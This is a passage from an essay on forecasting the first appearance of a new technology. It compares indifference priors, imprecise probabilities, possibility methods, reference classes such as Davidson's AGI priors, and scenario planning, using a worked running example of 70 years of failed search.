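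His reply is good because its reason for choosing one description doesn't depend on which feels natural. But it doesn't quite fit the question about the next ten years. When the forecaster converts her limits of 1 and 100 years to months, they become 12 and 1,200, so the change of unit does alter her problem. If she drops the limits, the weights add up to infinity, as they did for Sevilla and Erdil's rates.

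Jaynes recognises this. He describes complete ignorance of scale as an idealisation, and notes that a change from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy would transform any problem that people on Earth care about. In practice, he says, we always know something about the scale, and his prior applies only within the range we know. A forecaster who uses it must therefore choose a shortest and a longest wait, but she cannot derive either from ignorance. Raising the longest wait from 100 years to 1,000 lowers the chance of success within ten years from 50% to 33%. Keeping the longest wait at 100 years but reducing the shortest from a year to a day raises the chance to 78%.

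The next table shows the calculation for the running case, with the wait measured from the start of the search and the first 70 years excluded. Only the longest wait the forecaster considers possible varies, because the shortest possible wait has already passed and no longer affects the result.

| Longest wait allowed | Even over time | Even over its logarithm | Even over the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
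| 100 years | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 5.0% | 13% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 2.7% | 13% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

With a limit of 100 years, the three descriptions nearly agree, because the limit largely determines the answers. With longer limits, they differ by a factor of ten or more. The logarithm, the only one to pass Jaynes's test, gives answers from 37% to zero, depending on the limit. The last column hardly changes after the first row. Its final figure is Gott's 12.5%, because an even spread over the rate is the same as the 1/*T*² prior that Caves found in Gott's rule. That stability is convenient, but Jaynes's test provides no reason to believe the number.

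Jaynes's prior for repeated trials is even harder to use here. He imagines a population so confused by conflicting newspapers that giving everyone the same new evidence changes individual opinions but not their overall distribution. That distribution is proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is equivalent to starting with no virtual successes and no virtual failures. If every trial so far has had the same result, this prior puts nearly all its weight on every future trial having that result too. Jaynes thinks a chemist reasons this way about a jar of an unlabelled compound. When one small sample dissolves in water, she infers that the rest will too, whereas Laplace's rule gives only a two-thirds chance that the next sample dissolves. But after 70 failures, a forecaster using the same prior would conclude that the technology will never appear.

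Jaynes would not apply the prior that gives zero to a forecaster who already knows that success and failure are both physically possible. He recommends Laplace's even spread for her. So the choice between 12% and zero depends on whether the forecaster knows that the technology can exist at all. People often know this about a new machine, because nature already contains something similar or a calculation shows that the physics allows it. But a forecaster who has that evidence is no longer completely ignorant.

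Norton objects instead that two people, one measuring in minutes and the other in seconds, are not in the same state of knowledge, because both know that one figure will be sixty times the other. He would allow only exact swaps, where the same operation leads from either description to the other, as it does with wine and water. Even these can conflict, as the forecaster's original question illustrates. One swap replaces a wait of *t* years with 101 − *t*, which exchanges early dates for late ones. Another replaces it with 100/*t*, which exchanges long waits for short ones in proportion. Both map the range from 1 to 100 onto itself, and repeating either one undoes it. For the first swap to leave her probabilities unchanged, a wait under 50 years must be as probable as a wait over 51. For the second to do the same, a wait under 50 years must be as probable as a wait over 2. A wait over 51 years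 is then as probable as a wait over 2, which leaves no probability for anything in between. The same reasoning about a wait under 2 years removes all the probability between 50 and 99, and by choosing other starting points she can remove it from the whole range.

Real forecasters probably don't treat early and late dates as interchangeable, because they understand what a waiting time is. One could raise this as an objection to Norton, but it supports his case, since it means they can choose a prior only because they know something.

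### Why a probability cannot express ignorance

Norton blames these paradoxes on the assumption that a state of ignorance has to be represented by a probability distribution. Most people who discuss them blame the principle of indifference, which Norton thinks is close to a platitude.

The probabilities of an outcome and its negation add up to 100%, so a forecaster who gives a technology a 9% chance of appearing within ten years must be 91% confident that it won't. That confidence is reasonable if the 9% came from evidence about the engineering, but if it came from spreading probability evenly over years she knew nothing about, she has no evidence for it. *Cosmic Confusions* (Norton, 2010) describes this mistake as confusing a lack of support for a hypothesis with support for its negation. It also names a related error, the inductive disjunctive fallacy, in which someone adds up the probabilities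 of many possibilities on which the evidence is neutral and concludes that there is strong support for the claim that one of them is true.

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) compares two improbable claims about Shakespeare. The first is that *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If 20,000 different lengths seem equally plausible, indifference gives this a probability of 1 in 20,000. Someone might also give a tiny probability to the second claim, that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film based on the play. We would be astonished to learn that the second claim was true, but not at all surprised to learn that the first was. The probability alone doesn't show whether we have good reason to reject a claim or have no opinion about it.

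Norton proposes that a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief in every claim that could be true or false. He calls this degree of belief *I*, and it is not a number. In his parable, someone expecting a coded message about land and sea learns that she had the wrong code book and that every message means the opposite of what she thought. If she was truly ignorant, the discovery doesn't change how strongly she believes any message, so she must have believed each message as much as its negation. Applied to dates, this means that "within ten years", "within fifty years" and "not within fifty years" all get *I*. Degrees of belief no longer add up across years, so the paradoxes disappear.

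Norton acknowledges that his state of ignorance is not additive and cannot be updated by Bayes' rule, and he expects people to ask what use it is. He answers that it fits some physical systems whose laws leave their behaviour undetermined. A forecaster could not use it to compare two dates, and she could not use Bayes' rule to leave it, however many failures she observed.

Spreading probability evenly in the absence of knowledge did seem to work in a well-known case. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg considered the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space and which no theory could predict. He treated all values that would allow galaxies to form as equally probable beforehand, then weighted each by the number of galaxies it would produce. Benétreau-Dupin reports that the median of the resulting forecast was about 20 times the value astronomers later observed,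 while existing theories were wrong by 120 orders of magnitude. Many physicists counted this as a success. Norton still objects to the reasoning, and the case supports indifference less than it seems to, because the limits of the range and the weights within it came from physics.

Norton's argument is convincing about complete ignorance, but the forecaster in the running case knows that people have searched for 70 years and failed. Norton allows equal probabilities when someone knows enough to say which possibilities she should treat alike. The forecaster needs a method that uses her limited knowledge without assuming more than she knows.

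### Ranges in place of numbers

Many people who accept Norton's complaint still use probabilities but give up the single number. They represent a belief with a set of probability distributions, which statisticians call an imprecise probability. Benétreau-Dupin describes a version by the philosopher James Joyce, who compares the set to a committee. Each member holds ordinary probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule on the same evidence. The person they represent believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' estimates of the chance that the technology appears in the next ten years range from 6% to 12%, she believes that the chance is below 13% but has no opinion on whether it is above 10%.

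Joyce thinks that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them, and that a forecaster who excludes a distribution her evidence allows is pretending to have information. This also explains how the two improbable claims about Shakespeare differ. Every distribution the evidence allows gives a tiny probability to his having written the film, but these distributions differ widely on the length of the play.

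Norton thinks that a set of probability functions only imitates ignorance. Each function in the set adds probabilities in the usual way, so each still assigns a high probability to something. Benétreau-Dupin replies that no single function represents anyone's opinion, and that only what all the functions have in common counts as belief.

For repeated trials, the statistician Peter Walley worked out a simple model. Recall that a prior on the success rate acts like a number of imagined trials. Walley fixes their total, *s*, and lets the share of them that were successes, *a*, be anything between 0 and 1. Every value of *a* is a member of the committee. After *n* failures and no successes, each member gives the next trial a chance of

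$$\frac{s\,a}{n+s}$$

At one extreme, *a* is close to 1 and nearly all the imagined trials succeeded. With *s* = 1 and yearly trials, the probability that ten more years fail is then

$$\frac{70}{71}\times\frac{71}{72}\times\cdots\times\frac{79}{80}=\frac{70}{80}$$

so the chance of success in the next ten years is at most 12.5%. With *s* = 2 the product is (70 × 71)/(80 × 81), and the upper end is 23%. At the other extreme, *a* is close to 0 and the chance of success is as near to zero as one likes. The running case therefore gets a range from 0 to 12.5%, or from 0 to 23%.

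These upper ends match the answers from Sevilla and Erdil's formula with one and two virtual successes. Symmetry could not determine how many successes their forecaster should imagine, so Walley's forecaster keeps every number from none to *s*. She still has to choose *s*, which determines how quickly the range shrinks. Walley favoured values between 1 and 2, but ignorance doesn't require them.

| Years of failure so far | Upper end for the next 10 years, *s* = 1 | Upper end, *s* = 2 |
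|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 74% |
| 30 | 25% | 43% |
| 70 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 200 | 4.8% | 9.3% |

The lower end is 0 in every row. A failure can only reduce a member's estimate of the success rate, so the members that started close to zero stay there. A single success would raise every member's estimate, because it would add a real success to the imagined ones, and the lower end would rise to 1/(*n* + *s*) for the next trial. But for a technology that has never existed, that success is the event being forecast, so the lower end stays at 0 for as long as the forecast is needed.

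Given this range, the forecaster has reason to reject a claim that the technology has a 50% chance of appearing in the next decade, but not a claim that the chance is one in a million. To reject the lower figure, she would need another kind of evidence, such as successes in similar searches or signs of progress in this one.

### A range that never learns

Dropping *s* and admitting every possible distribution would make the committee represent complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100% for any outcome. Benétreau-Dupin notes that this committee would meet all of Norton's conditions. However, it would learn nothing from the evidence. After 70 failures, its range for the next ten years would still be 0 to 100%, because one member has been certain from the start that the technology would appear in year 71, and another that it would never appear. The range would be the same after 700 failures.

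Statisticians who use ranges therefore settle for what they call near-ignorance, in which they leave out the dogmatic priors and start with a broad but limited set, as Walley does by fixing *s*. This works well for most statistical problems, in which successes and failures both occur and the two ends of the range move towards each other. For a first appearance it solves only half of the problem, because the upper end falls but the lower end stays where it was. Excluding the dogmatic priors is also a concession, because it requires a judgement about which beliefs are reasonable, and people who defend a single prior say they are making the same kind of judgement.

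### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White pointed out in 2010 that evidence can make a probability range wider. In a version of his example, a forecaster knows nothing about whether *The Tempest* has more than 16,000 words, and she gives that claim a range of 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the answer paints over both faces of a fair coin. He writes "more" on one face and "not more" on the other, putting the true statement on the side that was heads. She can't tell which side was heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with "more" facing up.

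Before she looked, her probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the play has more than 16,000 words. Each committee member now gives heads the same probability they gave the claim about the play, so her belief about a fair coin has spread from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. The same thing would have happened if the coin had landed with "not more" facing up, so she knew before looking that she was about to lose her definite opinion about the coin. White finds this absurd and thinks she should stay at 50%.

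Joyce accepts the result. He argues that what she saw does bear on whether the coin landed heads, but that she can't tell in which direction, because that depends on a claim about which she has no definite opinion. In his view, 50% was right while her only evidence was that the coin was fair. He also denies that seeing "more" and seeing "not more" would leave her in the same state. The range would have the same ends either way, but the members who would be confident of heads after "more" would be confident of tails after "not more".

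This seems a reasonable defence of the model, and forecasters do meet evidence of this kind. Suppose a laboratory working on the technology suddenly stops publishing. Its researchers may be close to success and keeping their methods secret, or they may have given up. A forecaster who can't say which is more likely could sensibly become less definite about the date. White's example is harder to accept because the person in it starts with good evidence about the coin. If looking at a painted face can make her less definite about how the coin landed, she might prefer not to look, and it is strange for a theory of rational belief to give her a reason to avoid free information.

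### Elga's bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, objected in the same year that nobody can act sensibly on a range. His argument uses two bets on the same claim, with the amounts chosen here to suit the running case's range of 0 to 12.5%. The first bet pays the forecaster $10 if the technology does not appear within ten years and costs her $90 if it does. A moment later, someone offers her a second bet, which pays $95 if the technology appears within the ten years and costs $5 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens.

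Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the two bets. The bet against the technology is worth taking if the chance is below 10%, and the bet on it is worth taking if the chance is above 5%, so at any probability at least one bet is worth taking. But some of the committee think the chance is above 10%, and others think it is below 5%. Neither bet has every member's support, so she may refuse both in turn, even though taking both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga concludes that rational people must have single probabilities, even where the evidence is poor.

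Joyce's decision rule, as Benétreau-Dupin states it, requires a person to prefer one action to another when every member of the committee does. If she knows that both bets are coming, the rule forbids planning to refuse both, because every member agrees that taking both is better than taking neither. But once she has refused the first, the members disagree about the second on its own, so the rule permits her to refuse that too. She could take her earlier refusal into account, but Elga thinks this can't be right, because the second bet offers her the same gains and losses as it offers someone who never saw the first.

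Elga's argument depends on the decision rule as well as the range. Benétreau-Dupin lists five rules, some of which always rank the options because they judge an action by its worst or best expected result. A defender of ranges can therefore say that Elga has found a problem with a cautious way of acting, not with the belief behind it. This defence is weaker because not everyone agrees on a better rule. The alternatives also have drawbacks, which matter when someone has to act on a range of dates.

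### Possibility without a prior

Martin and colleagues reach the rule of succession by a different route. They agree that someone with no prior information should start with a completely open range, and that evidence never narrows such a range under Bayes' rule. They conclude that she should update it in some other way.

Their method assigns each possible success rate a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. This is the probability, if that rate were true, of getting a record that fits it no better than the actual record does. They measure fit by comparing the record's probability under that rate with its probability under the best-fitting rate. The result is a *p*-value, the quantity statisticians use in significance tests. A rate that fits the record perfectly has possibility 1, and one that would almost never produce such a record has a possibility close to 0.

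These degrees of possibility don't add up as probabilities do. The possibility that the rate lies in a range is the highest possibility of any rate in it, so a forecaster can't build up a large value by collecting many small ones. This avoids the mistake Norton complained of, in which neutral evidence about many outcomes becomes strong support for the claim that one of them will occur. If its assumptions about the trials are correct, the method is also guaranteed to give the true rate a possibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of cases.

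Martin and colleagues give an example with ten successes in ten trials. The method treats success and failure alike, so their results also apply to ten failures. A success rate of 10% then has a possibility of 0.42, and rates above about 27% have a possibility below 0.05. For the 70 failures in the running case, the same calculation puts the 0.05 cut-off at about 4.3% a year, or a 35% chance over ten years. This upper limit is higher than Walley's because it marks the point at which a success rate becomes hard to reconcile with the record, whereas Walley's is the highest forecast from a chosen set of priors.

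So a forecaster who starts with a completely open range can learn something from the 70 failures. They give substantial support to the claim that the annual chance is below 4.3%, but none to the claim that it is above one in a million, because a rate of zero fits them perfectly and keeps a possibility of 1. The lower end is still 0 here even without priors, whereas Walley's stayed at 0 because of the priors in his set.

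For a forecaster who has to name a single rate, Martin and colleagues recommend the one that minimises her expected error in the worst case the possibilities allow. They calculated this rate for runs of up to 30 trials that all had the same result. It generally fell between the rates given by Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, and equalled Laplace's at two trials. After 70 annual failures, those two methods give a 1.4% and a 0.7% chance of success in the next year, so the recommended rate would lie between them if the pattern held. Martin and colleagues present their method as an improvement because it doesn't require choosing a prior, but they admit that the numerical differences are small.

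The method requires the forecaster to believe that every trial has the same chance of success, which is doubtful for research, and to decide whether a trial is a year or an amount of effort. It also assumes that she has no prior knowledge. Martin and colleagues consider this more reasonable than assuming her knowledge fits one exact distribution, but still quite unrealistic. They are working on a version that can use whatever partial knowledge she has, which for a new technology would include how long earlier technologies took to develop.

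## The case for starting from reference classes

A forecaster who knows how long earlier technologies took has some evidence about when a new one will appear. The technology in the running case has never existed, but it is an ambitious goal that people have pursued for decades, and history contains many such goals. People reached some within a generation, took centuries to reach others, and gave up on still others. A reference class is a set of past cases like these that are similar enough to the new one to supply a starting frequency.

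To use Laplace's rule instead, the forecaster would have to ignore what she knows, including how rarely research projects succeed in their first year. Past cases also include successes, and without any successes the lower end of Walley's range stayed at zero after 70 years of failure. If a fair proportion of comparable searches succeeded within a century, that is evidence against a success rate of one in a million.

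### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this kind of reasoning the outside view. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he describes a team he assembled to write a school textbook. Its members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague on the team how similar groups had done, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Its members, including the colleague who knew how other groups had done, had all based their estimates on the details of their own project, which Kahneman calls the inside view.

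Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for forecasting costs. A planner collects finished projects of one type, such as urban railways, and works out the percentage by which each exceeded its budget. If the funder will accept a one-in-five risk of running short, the planner raises the new budget by the smallest percentage that would have covered four-fifths of the old projects. The procedure works well for railways because there are many of them and they are alike in the ways that affect cost, whereas a new technology has fewer comparable cases, and those have less in common.

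Davidson describes his report on AGI as taking an outside view. Kokotajlo has complained that people now use this term for much more than counting similar cases, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. The outside view's good reputation comes mainly from counting similar cases, and he objects when people use that reputation to support the other methods. He would rather they dropped the term and named the method they used. Davidson's report relies only partly on counting cases, since only one of his reference classes has a usable count. The others combine a few examples with a good deal of judgement.

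### From past cases to a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's model of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds. Call this first-trial probability 1/*N*. Laplace's rule fixes *N* at 2, but a forecaster who thinks the task is hard might choose 100 or 1,000. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* amounts to *N* − 1 virtual failures. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

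$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

To get the chance of success within the next *t* trials, she multiplies the chances of failure, as with Laplace's rule. Most of the terms cancel, and the result is

$$1-\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+t-1}=\frac{t}{N+n+t-1}$$

Before the search begins, *n* is 0, and this chance reaches one half when *t* is *N* − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with yearly trials therefore means a median wait of 299 years. Most people will find it easier to judge a median wait than the chance of success in a single year. The formula is Gott's with *N* − 1 years of failure added to the record, so someone who starts at 1/100 reasons as if the search had already failed for 99 years when it began.

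The same formula converts the success rate of a reference class into a value of *N*. In an example with invented figures, Davidson supposes that researchers solve 25% of hard problems in computer science within 20 years. Setting 20/(*N* + 19) equal to 25% gives *N* = 61.

This also fixes the problem that the results of Laplace's rule depend on the length of a trial. Suppose that 10% of comparable searches succeeded within 20 years. Yearly trials then give *N* = 181 and monthly trials give *N* = 2,161. Either way, the median wait is 180 years, and after 70 years of failure the chance of success in the next ten is 3.8%.

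Reference classes can also help the forecaster choose the number of virtual successes, a connection Davidson credits to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two academic reviewers of his report. If one class clearly fits the new technology and its members all took similar times, she can be confident about how hard the task is. She should then use more virtual successes, so that each failure lowers her estimate less. If several classes fit loosely and imply different levels of difficulty, she should use fewer. With *v* virtual successes, the chance for the next trial becomes 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson prefers values of *v* between a half and one. In the running case, using a half instead of one lowers the ten-year chance from 5.6% to 3.9% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and from 2.6% to 2.2% if it is 1/300.

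### Davidson's four classes

Davidson recommends listing several classes that seem relevant, using each to roughly constrain the first-trial probability, and weighting the constraints by how relevant each class is. He used four classes for AGI and treated each calendar year as a trial.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious aims of serious scientific fields | 11 achievements, median 75 years | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view; above 1/3,000 | Most informative |
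| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Rate at which mathematicians resolved them | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The aims of scientific fields matter most to Davidson because AGI is such an aim. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives dates for ten of the achievements. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but engineers had built a nuclear power plant by 1951. Chemists went from Antoine Lavoisier's definition of an element in 1789 to Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871. Doctors treated infections mostly with folk remedies in 1900, and by 1962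 they had most of today's classes of antibiotic. The achievements took 78 years on average. Davidson says that if AGI were typical of them, its first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50.

His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a field a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years. His reasons for going lower are that AGI may be harder than anything on the list, that it may need many separate breakthroughs, and that explicit goals set in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration. For the lower bound, he argues that giving a serious field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century would be overconfident, which rules out anything below about 1/3,000.

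The dates do not quite measure the wait for a first appearance. Some entries start when the technology already exists. The steam power entry runs from 1712, when the first commercial engine was already running, to 1860, when steam engines produced 80% of the power in the United States. The solar entry runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. Other entries start before anyone had the goal. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model of particle physics, because nobody had yet discovered the electron.

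The distinction matters because a useful version can come long after the first one. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, though improvements then come quickly. Davidson's definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work, so AGI in his sense is more like a steam engine in wide use than a prototype. His dates therefore suit AGI better than the running case, where the first success ends the search.

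The technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 provide a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious project, predicts implausibly many inventions, the first-trial probabilities are too high. Davidson supposes that researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, which gives an upper bound of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. Expecting fewer than 0.25 gives an upper bound of 1/300. He thinks the check is highly relevant in principle but puts very little trust in the numbers. They depend on an opinion about how many new technologies will appear in the next decade, which is close to the question the forecaster started with.

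Technologies that transformed work and society give another upper bound. The chance that AGI appears in a given year must be lower than the chance that some technology with a comparable effect appears. Davidson assumes that two such technologies have appeared in history and that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so a modern year counts for more than an ancient one. This gives a first-trial probability below 1/130. He likes this class partly because it quantifies a common objection to AGI, that anything with such large effects is unrealistic. But he admits that perhaps no past technology has matched AGI's effects, and two cases at most are little evidence for estimating a rate. The class does not help in the running case, because that case does not specify what the technology would do.

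Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts looked at how long mathematicians took to resolve notable conjectures that it had not explicitly selected for difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. If that rate were constant, mathematicians would resolve half of them within 118 years. Davidson's formula raises the median to 169 years from the same starting figure, because it treats the rate as uncertain and lowers it with each failure. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, and he rates this class the least informative of the four.

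He calls all four arguments fairly weak because in each case the class is of doubtful relevance, the data are poor, or both. He chose these classes because he could extract numbers from them, not because he thought they were the most relevant, and he says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If he had to choose one figure, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

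Davidson hopes that several weak arguments can together narrow the range, but they support its lower end less well than its upper end. Two of the classes give only upper bounds, which are compatible with a first-trial probability of one in a million. Apart from the conjectures, which he thinks least relevant, only the aims of scientific fields keep the estimate from falling much further. Hindsight may also have biased the range. A first-trial probability should be what someone would have judged in 1956, but Davidson chose his range knowing that the next 64 years brought no AGI. If that knowledge led him to choose lower numbers, the formula counts the same failures a second time.

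### The running case

With yearly trials, one virtual success and 70 failures, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/(*N* + 79).

| First-trial probability | Median wait expected at the start | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 0.9% |

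All but the first of these forecasts are lower than those from Laplace and Gott, because the forecaster now has a reason besides the failures to expect a long wait. Davidson's preferred range gives forecasts between 0.9% and 5.6%. Even his lower bound of 1/3,000 gives 0.3%, so a forecaster who accepts it can reject a forecast of one in a million. She could not do that from the 70 failures alone.

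A forecaster who wants one number must combine her reference classes, and how she combines them can matter as much as the classes themselves. Suppose one class suggests a first-trial probability of 1/50, another suggests 1/1,000, and she trusts them equally. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1/95 and a ten-year chance of 5.7%, while averaging the two values of *N* gives 525 and a ten-year chance of 1.7%. The problem with indifference recurs here, because weighting rates equally gives a different result from weighting waiting times equally.

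She can avoid it by treating the two classes as rival hypotheses. Under the class that suggests 1/50, 70 years of failure had a probability of 41%, and under the class that suggests 1/1,000, it had a probability of 93%. By Bayes' rule, their weights move from 50% each to about 31% and 69%, and the weighted average of their forecasts is 3.0%. Davidson combines his models this way at the end of his report. She still has to choose the starting weights, and Davidson says he set his by intuition.

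### Which cases to count

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report before its publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear in the opening pages, with papers that make readers search for them. Davidson's most important assumptions are his choice of reference classes and the numbers he draws from them. Epoch AI likewise says in its guide to the framework that the choice of classes greatly affects the conclusions.

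Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. They also suggested hard business problems, the gradual automation of jobs, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. Davidson replied that he was not sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

Estimates based on the time from idea to realisation can depend heavily on a single case, as the reviewers' own two examples show. Computers took about a century to get from Charles Babbage's designs to working machines. If that is the median wait, the running case gets 5.6%. Powered flight took more than 2,000 years if the count starts with the ancient Greeks, and a median wait of 2,000 years gives 0.5%. A forecaster could object that the Greeks were not seriously trying to build an aeroplane, but she would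 then need to decide when serious effort began for every technology in the class.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the event itself determines which one to use. Hájek, the philosopher who reviewed Davidson's report with Strasser, has argued that the problem affects every account of probability, not only those that count cases. Someone who relies on symmetry must choose which possibilities to treat alike, and her answer depends on that choice, as it did for the forecaster who could spread her probability over years or over rates. Someone who reports a personal degree of belief can avoid the choice, but then other people have no reason to share her belief. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to something. On this view, the technology has a probability of appearing within ten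 years only given some fact about it, such as that it is the aim of a scientific field or that it would transform society.

The difficulty of choosing a reference class is not a good reason to prefer symmetry, which has the same problem. But the forecaster still has to choose a class. Flyvbjerg's planner can often use data to choose. If tunnels exceed their budgets by more than bridges do, he can put them in separate classes, and if the colour of the trains makes no difference, he can ignore it. A forecaster with only two transformative technologies to study cannot run such tests, so she must rely on her own sense of which similarities matter.

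Other forecasts of unprecedented events have the same weakness. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for a prior on whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or take control from people. Freitas-Groff collected sets of events that such a catastrophe might be expected to resemble, but calls the exercise rough, notes that it required a number of subjective judgements, and encourages readers to adjust the result by intuition.

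The descriptions of the classes are also too vague to distinguish similar technologies. Davidson acknowledges that "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact" are imprecise, and that he would probably have reached the same numbers for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI. This is a defect in an AGI forecast, because different definitions can put its arrival decades apart.

### Forgotten failures

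People remember the technologies that worked. Davidson admits that he chose the achievements he used knowing they had succeeded, and that he left out many failed attempts. To allow for this, he divides the first-trial probability by three in his conservative estimate.

Whether three is enough depends on how many failures are missing from the list, which is impossible to tell from the successes alone. Half of the 11 achievements took 75 years or less, but a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that only 20% of searches succeed in that time. Lowering the share from half to 20% would take another 16 or 17 searches that had not succeeded by year 75, or about three failures for every two successes. If 100 such searches were missing, the same calculation would give a first-trial probability of about 1/1,440, and the chance in the running case would fall to 0.7%.

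Davidson gives two reasons to think the bias is limited. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps up its effort throughout, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a search that is still going after many decades has probably shown some promise. Second, most experts believe that AGI is feasible, and the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist in some form. These points have some force, but neither persistence nor belief in feasibility is a reliable sign, since alchemists tried to turn lead into gold for far longer than 70 years and also thought they could do it.

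A fairer sample would come from aims that people recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Davidson's list of technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 is one such record. We can't learn much about success rates from it yet, but in several decades someone could count how many of those technologies had appeared. Mathematical conjectures come closer to a fair sample than most inventions do, because mathematicians publish them while they are still open, though people may remember a conjecture better if someone eventually proves it.

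### Whether there is a first trial

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's guide made a more basic objection, denying that a "first trial" is clearly defined, that it has a sensible probability, or that this probability has any bearing on later trials. The reader called the resulting prior "useless". Real research programmes do not make a separate, complete attempt at the goal each year.

Davidson agrees that research is not a series of independent trials, but he denies that his method depends on it. In an appendix, he shows that the forecaster can leave out the trials and start directly with a distribution over the total time the search will need. With one virtual success, the probability that success comes in year *n*, as judged at the start of the search, is roughly

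$$\frac{N-1}{(N-1+n)^2}$$

This curve begins close to 1/*N* and falls to a quarter of its initial height by year *N* − 1, when the cumulative probability reaches one half. She can use it to describe her uncertainty without making any claim about how research works. The first-trial probability then only specifies the median wait, which makes sense even if the idea of a first trial doesn't.

Davidson concedes that without the trials there is no special reason to choose this curve over others, but he argues that its shape matters less than the forecaster's view of how hard the task is. If she chose another reasonable distribution with the same views about difficulty and failure, he expects her answer would change by less than a factor of two. The running case partly supports this. With a constant annual chance that failures never lower, her ten-year forecast would be 9.6% instead of 5.6% at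 a starting chance of 1/100, and 3.3% instead of 2.6% at 1/300. Moving from 1/100 to 1/300 on Davidson's curve would change her forecast by a larger factor. He does not claim that the argument is conclusive, and he examined only a few alternatives.

The commenter is partly right. The curve is highest in the first year, before researchers on a hard problem could finish even the preliminary steps. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and suggests starting the count later or using his model with several required steps. That model gives answers similar to the curve's after a few decades if the forecaster does not know how many steps remain. If she does know, she cannot include that information in the curve.

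Davidson deliberately excludes such evidence so that his result can serve as a prior, but he recognises that some people consider it the most important evidence there is. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. By 2026, when people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived, the same omission could make those estimates too low.

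## The case for reasoning from scenarios and causal models

Davidson leaves out what the technology needs in order to work and how much of that people already have, which is the evidence an engineer would look at first. Whether a fusion plant sells electricity at a profit by 2040 depends on how long it can confine a very hot gas and how long its walls last under bombardment by neutrons. The years since the search began and the time chemists took to reach the periodic table affect neither. These durations are rough signs of how hard a problem is, and a forecaster who can study the problem itself needs them less.

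In 1939, physicists who considered a bomb made of natural uranium thought it would weigh tonnes. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, but an aircraft could carry either amount. The calculation helped persuade the British government that a bomb could be built during the war, and the Americans tested one in 1945. A forecaster using Gott's formula or a list of past inventions would have had no reason to change her forecast in March 1940.

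"Scenario" can refer to several ways of reasoning about what a future event requires. Planners describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities, to test whether a plan would work in them. Some forecasters weight competing accounts of what a technology needs and average the results. Others write one detailed story and build a quantitative model to go with it.

### Scenarios without probabilities

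Herman Kahn popularized the method in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, an American research institute that advised the Air Force on nuclear strategy. He invented sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war, so that officers would have to think about what they would do at each step. Pierre Wack brought similar methods to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team pointed out that oil-exporting countries would soon have good reasons to hold back supply, and described a world in which they did and the price jumped. Shell's managers had already thought about such a world when Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973.

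Neither man was trying to predict when an event would happen. Wack judged a scenario by whether it changed what managers noticed and decided. He advised against giving managers a high, a middle and a low case, because they would treat the middle one as the forecast.

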